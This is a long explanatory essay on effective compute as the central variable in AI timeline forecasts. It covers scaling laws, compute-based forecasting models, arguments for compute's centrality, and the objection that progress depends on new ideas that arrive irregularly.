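# Objections to effective compute as the central variable in AI forecasts

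## What effective compute means and how forecasts use it

Forecasters use effective compute to measure progress in artificial intelligence (AI) on a single scale. It is the amount of arithmetic used to train an AI model, multiplied by a factor for how efficiently current methods use that arithmetic. Since 2020, several influential forecasts of when AI will match human professionals have relied on it, as have estimates of how fast AI might improve once it does most AI research itself. Critics think this measure obscures more about AI progress than it shows, though they disagree a good deal about what it obscures.

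### Counting the arithmetic

The unit is the FLOP: one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, on decimal numbers. (FLOP/s, which people often confuse with it, is a speed, the number of operations a chip performs each second.)

Training sets the very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, in a language model. Holden Karnofsky, on the blog Cold Takes, describes training as trial and error on a massive scale. The model guesses the next word of a text, and the training program compares the guess with the real word, adjusts the parameters slightly, and repeats this over an enormous body of text. The total number of FLOP in a run is its training compute, which grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters times the amount of text. GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott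 Alexander's retrospective on the best known of these forecasts. By 2023 the largest run had reached about 10^25 FLOP.

AI models are trained in stages. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) sketches how a developer might train one to automate customer service calls. (TAI is transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution.) The developer first trains the model on a large, general body of internet text until it writes sensible English, then on transcripts of real calls. The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which people rate the model's answers and further training makes it more likely to give the kind they rate highly. The first stage is called pretraining, and everything after it is post-training. For years pretraining used by far the larger share of the compute, and the classic evidence on the effects of extra compute comes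 from it.

That evidence takes the form of scaling laws, fitted curves that say how a model's prediction error falls as compute, parameters and data grow. Hoffmann and colleagues published the most widely used one in 2022, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, later built a forecast on it. It has the form

L = E + A·N^(−α) + B·D^(−β)

where L is the error in predicting text, N the number of parameters and D the amount of training data. E is a floor that no amount of training removes, and the other letters are constants that come from fitting the curve to experiments. With Epoch AI's central values for the exponents, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, ten times as many parameters cut the second term by about 54 per cent, and ten times as much data cuts the third by about 48 per cent. The next tenfold increase brings the same proportional cut again. So the returns are regular, but each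 step costs a multiple of the one before. That is why researchers plot compute on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances stand for equal multiples.

### A better method as a shift to the left

The standard picture, which Epoch AI draws in a newsletter essay on software progress, is a graph with training compute on the logarithmic horizontal axis and capability on the vertical axis. Software progress is the fall over time in the training compute needed for a given capability. Models of one kind, trained at several sizes, lie along a rising line. A better method, such as improved filtering of the training text or a change in how the network keeps track of word order, reaches each level of capability with less compute, so its line sits to the left of the old one. The term "capability" is deliberately loose here. Epoch AI suggests measuring it by its own index of benchmark results or by the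 logarithm of the time horizon, which is the length of task (in skilled human working time) that a model completes half the time.

The distance between the two lines is the compute-equivalent gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* defines it as the FLOP an old algorithm, called the reference algorithm, would need for a given result, divided by the FLOP the new one needs. If the reference algorithm reaches capability f(C) with C FLOP, a new method with a gain of k reaches f(k·C) with the same C FLOP, and k·C is its effective compute. Because log(k·C) = log k + log C, a constant k moves every point on the curve left by the same distance, so the two lines stay parallel.

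Researchers can measure a gain directly by training small models with and without a change and comparing the results. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) did this with small language models and found a combined gain of up to 3.5× from the changes that helped at every size it tested.

 An unimproved model, in other words, would have needed up to 3.5 times the training compute to do as well.

Suppose a developer's largest run this year uses 10^26 FLOP, with this year's methods as the reference, and that physical compute then grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold.

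| | Physical compute (FLOP) | Efficiency multiplier | Effective compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 10^26 | 1 | 10^26 |
| After one year | 4 × 10^26 | 3 | 1.2 × 10^27 |
| After two years | 1.6 × 10^27 | 9 | 1.44 × 10^28 |

After two years the run performs 16 times as much arithmetic, but matching its result with the starting methods would take 144 times as much. These round rates are close to the ones Alexander takes from Epoch AI: 3.6× for compute and 3.0× for efficiency, or about 10.7× together. Forecasters often quote such growth in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* puts recent progress at about 15× a year, or 1.2 orders of magnitude, and uses the same unit to guess at what AI could do after a year of fully automated AI research.

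The figure of 1.44 × 10^28 operations is a claim about how well the old method would have done at a size nobody tried. No computer in the example performs that many operations. The figure also needs a reference year to be meaningful. Cotra uses FLOP at the efficiency of 2020 methods, while Epoch AI's 2023 forecast uses FLOP at the efficiency of 2023 methods, so readers have to convert one number before comparing the two.

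Measuring progress in effective compute also assumes that an advance that gives the same capability for less compute will give more capability for the same compute. Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, can do the first without the second. DistilBERT, an early case that Epoch AI cites, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities for about 3 per cent of the training compute, which looks like a gain of thirtyfold or more. But because the small model depends on the large one, a developer who already has the large compute budget can't use distillation to reach new capabilities.

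### From the quantity to a date

Compute-based forecasts start from the premise, stated in Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, that the availability of useful compute matters more than any other factor in AI progress. A forecast then needs estimates of how much compute will be available and how much is required.

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy writes the supply as a product:

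effective compute in the largest run = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Multiplying the last two factors gives physical compute. In its 2023 forecast, Epoch AI estimated that the year's largest training run would cost $61 million and that a dollar bought about 4 × 10^17 FLOP, for a total of roughly 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Forecasters project each factor forward, usually with a ceiling, since spending on one training run can't outgrow the world economy.

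The requirement is a separate estimate of how much effective compute the AI in question needs, and the forecast date is the year in which supply passes it. In the example, if the requirement is 10^30 FLOP with today's methods, the gap is four orders of magnitude. Supply grows by about 1.08 orders of magnitude a year, so it reaches the requirement in 3.7 years. A requirement a thousand times larger would add only 2.8 years if growth continued at that rate.

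Cotra's report set the pattern for forecasts that use effective compute. According to Epoch AI's visual guide to the report, Cotra forecast when transformative AI will arrive by estimating how much compute it would take to train with 2020 methods, and when some project could afford that much. Cotra based the first estimate on biological anchors, which are estimates drawn from the brain, a human lifetime or evolution. For the second, Cotra combined trends in algorithms, computing prices and spending, with spending on a training run capped at 1 per cent of the largest country's GDP.

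Epoch AI's Direct Approach kept the supply side and replaced the anchors with a scaling law. It estimates the compute needed to train a model whose scientific writing is so close to an expert's that a human judge would need thousands of words or more to tell them apart. Epoch AI treats this estimate as a soft upper bound, because developers may find a way to reach the same ability with less compute than imitating people's text requires. Its simulation draws values for every input many times, and the probability of transformative AI by a given year is the share of draws in which supply has passed the requirement by then.

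Davidson added a feedback loop: as effective compute grows, AI automates more tasks, including research on software and chips, and that research makes effective compute grow faster. Davidson focused mainly on the gap in effective compute between AI that could readily perform 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and AI that could perform all of them. The report's best guess is four orders of magnitude, within a plausible range of one to eight.

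Current models still work this way. AI 2027, a 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project that runs from superhuman coders to superintelligence, drew on forecasts of effective compute growth. AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) discusses this topic. The project's later AI Futures Model also uses effective compute, but it uses the performance of existing AI to estimate how much is needed. This estimate was first based on time horizons, and since 2026 it has also drawn on company revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers.

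Thomas Kwa cut that model's 33 parameters to eight in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). Kwa writes effective compute as C × S, compute times software efficiency, and puts a curve in place of the single threshold:

f = σ(v·(log(C·S) − log E))

Here f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can automate, E the effective compute at which it can automate half, and σ an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. The constant v sets how quickly f rises as effective compute grows. Raising f from 50 to 73 per cent requires multiplying effective compute by e^(1/v), which is between about 4.5 and 67 over Kwa's range for 1/v. Kwa names two key uncertainties behind the resulting dates. One is how to measure algorithmic progress, which affects the estimated supply of effective compute, and the other is how effective compute relates to the automation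 of real tasks, which affects the estimated requirement.

### What the multiplier takes for granted

A single multiplier is accurate only if better methods help every skill equally. OpenAI, which published some of the early measurements of algorithmic efficiency, cautioned that it had only a few data points on a few tasks and that the trends might not carry over to others. The Direct Approach had this problem because its baseline rate came from image recognition. Epoch AI multiplied that rate by a correction for potentially transformative models and based the size of the correction on an internal poll.

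Drawing the lines as parallel also assumes that a method that triples effective compute in a small experiment will triple it in the largest run. Epoch AI has published a counterexample, a memory-saving technique that helps small models only a little and large models much more. Forecasts usually assume as well that software improves smoothly from year to year. Davidson states this assumption, and also assumes that some amount of compute would have been enough to train human-level AI with the ideas of 2020, so that later ideas only reduce the amount needed.

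Multiplying software efficiency by compute treats them as separate factors, so software can keep improving at its usual pace while the largest training run stays the same size. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) drops this assumption. In its model, investment in compute contributes to algorithmic progress, so a slowdown in that investment also slows algorithmic progress.

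Critics press on these assumptions, and on some that the formula never mentions:

- Progress turns on new ideas that arrive irregularly, and a paradigm change, a shift to a different way of building AI, is not a discount on the old way.
- Training data drives capability in its own right, and the multiplier files its improvement under better algorithms.
- Skilled researchers and the institutions they work in set the pace, and chips are only one of the things they need.
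- The concept is circular, because forecasters infer the efficiency factor from the same gains in capability that effective compute is supposed to explain.
- The computation in a brain, a lifetime or evolution is no guide to the computation that training an AI will take.
- Nobody has measured past software progress well enough to project it forward.
- The gain from a new method depends on the size of the run, so no one multiplier holds at every scale.
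- Models now learn a great deal after pretraining and reason at length before they answer, which leaves it unclear whose FLOP to count.
- Estimates of the requirement differ by so many orders of magnitude that a precise account of the supply says little about the date.

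## The case for putting compute at the centre of a forecast

Forecasters who build on compute rarely deny that ideas, data and people matter. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, the 2018 analysis that prompted much of this work, lists algorithmic innovation, data and compute as the three factors behind AI's advance. OpenAI chose to study compute because it is unusually easy to quantify, while the other two are hard to track. Defenders have since added a stronger, causal argument. Researchers need compute to run the experiments that produce better algorithms, so a forecast of compute is partly a forecast of algorithms.

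### A quantity that outsiders can count

FLOP are physical operations on chips, and OpenAI counted them in two ways. Where a paper described the network fully, OpenAI multiplied the operations needed for one training example by the number of examples and the number of passes through them. Where details were missing, it multiplied the number of chips by their top speed, the length of the run, and the fraction of top speed that chips reach in practice, which it usually put at a third. For AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that popularised deep learning, the first method gives 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP and the second 5.0 × 10^17. OpenAI aimed to be accurate to within a factor of two or three for models since 2012, and within a factor of ten for older ones.

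Errors of that size are small compared with the range of the full record. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) covers 123 milestone systems from 1952 to 2022, whose training compute ranges from about 10^4 to nearly 10^24 FLOP. Training compute doubled roughly every 21 months until 2010 and every six months after that. A separate group of very large models appeared in late 2015, and their training compute doubled about every ten months.

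Good records don't settle every argument about the growth rate, though. OpenAI found a doubling time of 3.4 months for 2012 to 2018, which is more than elevenfold growth a year. Another analyst found a doubling time of more than two years for 2018 to 2020, which is at most 1.4-fold growth a year. Sevilla and colleagues attribute the disagreement to small samples that mixed ordinary models with very large ones.

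Ideas, talent and data quality have no data series comparable to the one for compute. Forecasters can count researchers or words of text, but these counts don't distinguish brilliant researchers from mediocre ones or good text from bad. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) measures algorithmic progress by the compute it saves, and reports that matching AlexNet took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012.

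### How fast compute is growing

The growth rates below come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, except for the length of training runs, which Epoch AI estimated separately.

| Quantity | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models, since 2020 | 5× |
| Cost of training them | 3.5× |
| AI chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49× |
| Length of frontier training runs, since 2020 | 1.4× |
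| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× |

Epoch AI gives a 90 per cent interval of 4× to 6× for annual growth in training compute. At 5× a year, training compute doubles every 5.2 months, and the total increase since 2020 is about 10,000-fold. Multiplying the growth in spending by the growth in performance per dollar gives 5.2×, close to the growth in compute. On a logarithmic scale, about three quarters of that comes from spending, so a forecast of training compute depends mostly on how fast spending will grow.

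Budgets are partly visible in advance. In February 2026 Epoch AI projected $155.1 billion of capital spending for the first quarter, and the actual figure was $156.1 billion, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the year's AI spending by the largest cloud companies at nearly $700 billion. Construction gives more notice, since a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. The largest known data centre has the computing capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, and Epoch AI expects a Meta site to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028.

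However, a projection made halfway through a quarter is an easy test. *AI and Compute*, a 2022 report from CSET, a Georgetown University think tank, argued that the previous decade's growth in compute could not last and might already be slowing. Growth since 2020 has been slower than the tenfold a year OpenAI reported in 2018, but it has not come close to stalling.

Several limits on scaling are now close. Longer training runs have supplied about a third of the scaling since 2018, but runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, and Epoch AI expects developers to reach that length around 2027. The leading labs' compute has also grown faster than the world's stock of chips because they have taken a larger share of it. Epoch AI points out that once they hold most of the stock, their growth depends on how fast the whole industry can build chips.

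Compute has also become harder to count, because developers publish less. The largest known training run is still Grok 4, a mid-2025 model, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate of Google DeepMind's total compute at the end of 2025 ranges from about 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents. Compute is still measured far better than talent or ideas, but by a smaller margin than when OpenAI could count it from published papers.

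### The historical argument

The best-known case for giving compute this place is *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019). Sutton argues from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit computation eventually outperform the alternatives by a large margin, because computation keeps getting cheaper. During a single project, a researcher has a roughly fixed amount of computation, so they improve results by building in human knowledge of the problem. This helps at first, but progress then levels off, and a method that uses the much larger computers available by then overtakes it.

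Sutton's first case is chess, where deep search on special hardware beat the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. Search and learning from self-play succeeded at Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract in a competition in the 1970s, and deep learning later relied even less on human knowledge. Computer vision researchers gave up hand-designed features such as edges for networks that learn their own.

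These cases are better evidence about which methods to favour than about whether compute alone predicts progress, since someone had to invent search, self-play and deep networks before more compute could improve them. Sutton also chose cases where the winner was already known, and the essay includes no count of compute-heavy approaches that failed.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) is a more systematic test. It covers 809 language models released between late 2022 and early 2025, and relates each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to its training compute, release period and developer. Compute explains 32 per cent of the differences in score across all the models. For the best model, the share is 77 per cent in the first period and 88 per cent in the last. Algorithmic progress shared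 across the field multiplied effective compute by 7.5 over those years, while the top model's physical compute grew about 5,000-fold.

The figure of 5,000 depends on an outside estimate of about 4 × 10^27 FLOP for one model, GPT-4.5. That is eight times Epoch AI's figure for the largest known run. When Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without such estimates, compute was still the largest contributor at the frontier.

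Ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds of a model's score (the logarithm of right answers over wrong ones) in the full sample, but only 0.47 among the larger half of the major developers' models. At the lower rate, a 5,000-fold increase in compute accounts for about 1.7 points of the 2.5-point rise in log-odds between the best early and late models. At the full-sample rate, it would account for more than the entire rise. So compute is still the main factor at the frontier, but by a smaller margin than the headline result implies. The analysis also leaves out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and now lead the field.

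### Compute as a cause of better algorithms

An objector can accept all this and still say that algorithms are a separate cause that advances at its own pace. Defenders reply that researchers find better algorithms by training and testing models, which takes compute. OpenAI noted in its 2020 work on efficiency that better algorithms let researchers run more experiments for the same time and money, which speeds up later research much as extra compute would. By the same reasoning, extra compute leads to better algorithms by letting researchers run more experiments.

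In November 2025, Whitfill and colleagues turned this reasoning into a model that forecasts time horizons as measured by METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) puts GPT-4's horizon at 4 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, was about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

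The model begins with two equations:

Y = F(A·C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β)·E^λ

In the first equation, Y is the time horizon, C is training compute and A is the algorithmic multiplier, so A·C is effective compute. F is a function assumed, at this stage, only to be smooth. The second equation describes research, with A improving faster when developers use more compute, E, for experiments. The exponent λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β sets how quickly good ideas become harder to find.

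The next step is to rewrite the first equation in growth rates. With g for the growth rate of each quantity,

g_Y = ε·(g_C + g_A)

where ε is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1 per cent.

Dividing the second equation by A shows that A's growth rate, g_A, is proportional to E^λ / A^β. This rate rises when the numerator grows faster than the denominator and falls when it grows more slowly. It therefore settles where the two grow at the same rate, which gives g_A = (λ/β)·g_E. With compute growing as fast as it has been, this adjustment takes only months.

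Suppose finally that training and experiments each keep a fixed share of total research compute, R. Then g_C and g_E both equal g_R, and

g_Y = ε·(1 + λ/β)·g_R

METR's horizons had doubled every seven months since 2019, and OpenAI's research compute had also grown at a steady rate from 2018 to 2025. If both growth rates, g_Y and g_R, are constant, ε must be constant too, so F is a power law. Horizon growth is then proportional to compute growth, so halving compute growth would halve horizon growth.

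Whitfill and colleagues put ε at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. With those values, a tenfold increase in research compute makes the horizon nearly eight times as long. A little over half of the effect comes directly from larger training runs, and the rest through better algorithms.

Whitfill and colleagues tested the direct part on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within a family differ in size but share nearly the same methods, so A stays fixed while C varies. A single slope fitted both families well, with an R² of 0.91 (1 would be a perfect fit), or 0.95 after correcting for models trained on too much or too little data for their size. The curve flattened somewhat at the top, and most of the horizons were inferred from other benchmarks. They call the evidence consistent with their theory but not decisive.

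### What a compute slowdown would do

For future compute, the model uses OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, as reported by *The Information* in 2025, and holds growth at the 2029–2030 rate afterwards. Compute growth slows from about 2028. The model therefore projects that AI will complete one-month tasks half the time in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the old trend implies. At 80 per cent reliability, the delay is seven years. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress needed to reach them falls in the slow period.

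When Whitfill and colleagues built the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data into the forecast, the delay in reaching one-week tasks at 50 per cent reliability grew from two years to seven. One change in the shape of F made this much difference, so the dates seem best read as illustrations, which is how the note presents its main scenario.

The forecast dates also depend on the level of today's horizons, whereas the proportionality result depends only on their growth rate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. Doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. However, a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. A shift that large would move a milestone's forecast date by about eight months at the old pace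 of growth, and by more once growth has slowed.

The model's strongest assumption is that experimental compute is the only input to research. This excludes a software-only singularity, in which AI researchers improve AI ever faster on a fixed stock of chips. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and limit the model to the period before any such feedback takes hold. They also tried a version with human researchers as a second input. In that version, halving compute growth cut horizon growth by about 45 per cent, close to the 50 per cent in the original model. But it assumes that staff grow 1.6-fold a year, and AI labour could grow far faster.

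### Does being easy to measure make compute important?

A forecaster who picks a variable because it has good data may overlook others that matter more. AI Impacts' *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, an early reply to OpenAI, argued that the figures for compute growth alone should not much change anyone's view of when advanced AI will arrive. They would matter to someone who also had good evidence that a certain amount of compute is nearly sufficient for advanced AI, and that compute will reach that amount before its growth stops. The author thought this would be very hard to show.

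The best defence of compute's central role is that experiments provide evidence of its causal effect. Researchers can train the same model with ten times the compute, change little else, and watch the result improve. They cannot rerun a laboratory's year with half the talent to test talent's effect in the same way. A second defence is that extrapolating quantitative trends has probably had a better record than intuition alone, as the AI Futures Project argues in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). A measured quantity also lets critics see where a forecast went wrong. Neither defence requires compute to be the largest cause of progress, and software accounts for most of the progress in the majority of the project's simulations.

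The experiments cover only part of the causal chain, though. Training larger models shows that more compute improves results with a given method, but not how much of the next method's improvement came from having more compute for experiments. For that link the model relies on two series having grown together, and any two quantities that grow exponentially fall on a straight line when plotted against each other on logarithmic axes. If horizons grow 3.3-fold a year and OpenAI's staff grows 1.6-fold, then horizons rise as roughly the 2.5th power of headcount, and the fit is as good as the fit to compute. *A (Slightly) Mechanistic Theory for Exponentially Increasing AI Time Horizons?* (Sourbut, 2026) attributes the same curve mostly to data.

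This matters because, if algorithms kept improving at their usual pace regardless of compute, halving compute growth would cut horizon growth by only about a quarter on the model's own values. We can distinguish the two accounts only in a period when the series diverge.

Growth in capabilities has begun to diverge from growth in compute. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, points out that time horizons for recent models had been doubling about every 3.5 months, or growing tenfold a year, without any matching acceleration in compute. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found an acceleration on three of four measures, with progress two to three times faster among reasoning models. Those three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where developers can train models easily because answers can be checked automatically. Epoch AI's essay on software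 progress also notes that capabilities rose over a year in which training compute barely grew.

Horizon growth is therefore no longer steady, so one of the two facts behind the proportionality result no longer holds. A defender can reply that the boost was temporary and came from expanding reinforcement learning from a very small share of developers' compute. The forum post makes this argument and predicted that the old pace would return in 2026 or 2027, once that share had become large.

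Evidence from inside one developer so far counts against putting compute at the centre. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that capabilities are advancing at about twice their rate from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's own research work probably accounts for most of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check this attribution. Anthropic's spending on compute was also rising about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

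In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) takes the doubling as evidence against strong bottleneck views, on which extra research labour achieves little without extra compute. The compute-only version of the Whitfill model is one such view. Davidson still finds it plausible that a shortage of compute for experiments will limit progress later, as AI labour becomes more abundant. A clean test would need compute growth to slow while AI labour kept expanding, which could happen from about 2028 on OpenAI's 2025 projections.

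## The view that progress turns on new ideas, which arrive irregularly

Even if compute helps researchers find better algorithms, the amount of compute may not predict what they will find or when. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, made this objection in 2021 in a long imagined dialogue with forecasters, which runs from 1988, with the roboticist Hans Moravec, to 2020, with Open Philanthropy, which had commissioned Cotra's report. Scott Alexander described the dispute a year later in *Biological Anchors*. Cotra's report gave transformative AI a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100. Yudkowsky expected it sooner, but objected mainly that the method could not produce a meaningful date.

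### Three factors and one graph

On Yudkowsky's account, the arrival of human-level AI depends on how much computing hardware is available, how much researchers know about building AI, and how much hardware AI needs at each level of knowledge. Write H(t) for the hardware available in year t, K(t) for the knowledge, and R(K) for the hardware that people with knowledge K would need. AI arrives in the first year when

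H(t) ≥ R(K(t))

Forecasters have good graphs of H but none of K, and nobody knows the function R. Because knowledge accumulates, the requirement must be falling and should eventually fall below H, but we can't tell from this in which year it will happen. Yudkowsky compares the problem to a joke law that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were exactly true, nobody could use it to predict when the world would end, because nobody knows today's minimum.

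The main historical example is Moravec's 1988 projection that before 2010 supercomputers would reach 10 trillion operations per second, an estimate of the human brain's computing power. They reached that speed in 2008, and human-level AI did not follow. Readers of Moravec's book objected that Yudkowsky had been unfair, since Moravec also expected the same power in a $1,000 personal computer by 2030 and seemed to place humanlike machines nearer to that date. Either way, the hardware forecast was very accurate but left the date of AI uncertain by a couple of decades.

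Effective compute is an attempt to supply the missing graphs by replacing R(K(t)) with R₀/A(t), where R₀ is the requirement with today's methods and A(t) is the efficiency multiplier. Cotra assumed that the multiplier doubles every two to three years. Yudkowsky replied that the people who build advanced AI will use a different method rather than a more efficient version of the current one, because researchers look for whatever gets results soonest and most cheaply. If the current approach would take until 2050, they have three decades to find another, which may use computation so differently that R₀ doesn't apply to anything anyone builds. Moravec, for example, counted the operations needed to run a mind but left out training, because most AI programs in 1988 had no large training phase.

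### Running the trend backwards

If efficiency has improved at a steady rate, older methods should match newer results with a predictable amount of extra compute. Yudkowsky applied this reasoning to three cases. The table shows how much extra compute each would need, depending on how often the compute required for a given result halves.

| Result to match | Methods allowed | Halving every 2 years | Every 2.5 years | Every 3 years |
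|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | those of 2017, without the Transformer | 2× | 1.7× | 1.6× |
| AlphaGo, 2016 | those of 2006 | 32× | 16× | 10× |
| The best systems of 2021 | those of 2006 | 181× | 64× | 32× |

The Transformer is the network design behind today's language models. Yudkowsky's own round figures were 2×, 8 to 16×, and about 50×, all of which looked clearly too small.

2006 is the clearest case, because neural networks then could not make use of more compute. Training corrects a network by passing an error signal back from the output through each layer. In deep networks the signal tended to shrink or blow up. If each layer passes on a quarter of the signal, about one part in 17 million survives twelve layers, so the early layers learn almost nothing however long the run lasts. In 2006 Geoffrey Hinton and Ruslan Salakhutdinov were just beginning to publish a workaround, which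 was to train the layers separately first to give the whole network a better starting point. Even that worked only for networks that weren't too deep, and making them wider instead didn't help much.

The Netflix Prize, a million-dollar contest to predict how people would rate films, shows how good researchers once used spare compute. The winning entry in 2007 combined 107 models from about half a dozen families, including nearest-neighbour methods, matrix factorisation and small two-layer networks. Today a team with that much compute would probably train one larger model. In 2007 there was no standard way to get better results by doing that, so the team averaged many models to reduce noise.

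Averaging soon runs out. If each model's error has variance σ², and any two models' errors have correlation ρ, the error variance of an average of M models is

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/M

Adding models shrinks only the second term, so with ρ = 0.5, going from 107 models to 1,070 would reduce the variance by less than 1 per cent. Even with fifty times the compute, the winning entry of 2007 would not have been anything like a system of 2021.

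The backtest is a strong objection to a halving rate that is supposed to hold for every result and every starting date, but a weaker one to what Cotra needed to assume. Cotra's rate came mainly from Hernandez and Brown's work on matching AlexNet, a level that the old method had reached by definition. Cotra then projected the rate forward from 2020, when the leading methods were already improving with compute over many orders of magnitude. Yudkowsky acknowledged that 2020 differed from 2006 in this way, adding only that the limit had not appeared yet. In a passage that Astral Codex Ten reprints, Cotra had also distinguished steady improvements from breakthroughs that bring a requirement down from impossible to feasible. The backtest shows that a steady rate can fail across a change of paradigm, but the past can't settle whether such a change was imminent in 2020.

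People could run a similar test in chess. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who took part in the 2021 discussion, compared Fritz, the program that won the 1995 world computer championship, with a much later program. Modern software would have won that championship with about a fiftieth of the compute. Modern hardware would have made the winning performance well over a thousand times cheaper, so hardware did more on this measure. But software did more if the target is the 2015 level of play, because the old algorithms basically can't be scaled up that far, which means the gain from software has no practical limit.

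### When the old method never gets there

A compute-equivalent gain assumes that the old method would match the new one if it had enough compute. But scaling laws have a floor, and different methods may have different floors. Suppose the old method's error is

L = 2 + (C/C₀)^(−0.15)

where C₀ is some starting amount of compute. To match a new method with an error of 2.1, the old one needs 4.6 million times C₀. To match an error of 2.01, it needs about 2 × 10^13 times C₀. If the new method reaches 2.0, no amount will do, and the gain is infinite or undefined. The new method's own progress from 2.1 to 2.0 could be perfectly ordinary.

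A defender of effective compute can always express a new idea as a finite efficiency gain by comparing it with an inefficient enough old method. In *Biological Anchors*, Alexander points out that a program could in principle play Go by searching every possible continuation of the game, which makes every later Go program a more efficient way of doing something already possible. Alexander has a Victorian scientist reason the same way: one could reach space by standing a ship on its end and climbing it, so the remaining task is to build a more efficient ship. Such a multiplier is useless for forecasting. If the gain over exhaustive search were 10^100, a compute requirement that halved every 2.5 years would take about 830 years to fall that far.

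Defenders made a better reply in the 2021 discussion. They argued that extra compute helps any given algorithm only within a certain range, beyond which returns fall steeply. Old and new algorithms perform about equally well within the old algorithm's range, and a new one matters mostly because it extends that range. If researchers reliably find a new algorithm soon after the last one reaches its limit, capability can rise quite smoothly with compute through several changes of method.

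This is a coherent account of how compute could predict progress without being its only cause. But it depends heavily on the word "reliably", which requires new ideas to arrive on schedule and the curve to keep roughly the same slope from one kind of algorithm to the next. Another participant asked why the slope should stay the same, and the best available answer was the empirical finding that progress in hardware had been larger than the gains from new algorithms in the cases people had studied.

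Davidson has since addressed more directly the question of whether a new paradigm might be worth an infinite amount of compute in the old one, replying that the size of the gain depends on which paradigm is used to measure it. Davidson imagines a paradigm in which each doubling of compute adds as much capability as a thousandfold increase does today. Since 1,000 is about 2^10, an advance worth ten orders of magnitude on the old scale is worth only about one on the new scale. AI could therefore make more than ten years' worth of progress, at the pace of 2020 to 2025, while effective compute grew enormously by the old measure but modestly by the new one.

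That keeps the concept consistent, since both numbers describe the same advance, but it doesn't fix the forecast. The old and new lines on the graph are no longer parallel, so no constant factor converts a requirement in one unit into the other. The number on the old scale also comes from extending a curve far past anything anyone could run, and it exists only if the old method keeps improving over that whole range. A forecaster could switch to the new scale only after someone had found the new paradigm, which is too late for forecasts made before then.

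### How irregular is algorithmic progress?

This objection would matter little if such jumps were rare, and *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) found that they mostly were. Chess programs gained about 50 Elo points (the standard measure of playing strength) a year for four decades. Go programs improved by about one stone a year for three decades, and the largest number anyone had factored grew by about 5.5 digits a year for two decades. Improvements tended to be incremental and fairly smooth from year to year. In many of these areas, algorithms contributed between half as much to progress as hardware did and about the same amount.

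Grace warned that this evidence was not a fair sample, because people tend to collect data on problems where progress has been fast. Programs for Boolean satisfiability, a family of logic problems, improved by 5 to 15 per cent a year in open competitions, and much faster in surveys whose problems were chosen afterwards. Even within the competitions, gains varied widely between problems. The data also stop in 2013, before AlphaGo, so they don't cover deep learning's effect on the steady trend in Go.

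Thompson and Sherry, in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021), found a much more irregular history. They used 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to trace 113 families of algorithms. A family includes every exact method for solving one problem, such as sorting a list. They counted an improvement only if it changed how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem. On average, a family had 1.44 improvements after its first algorithms. About half the families improved little or not at all, while 14 per cent improved at average rates above 1,000 per cent a year.

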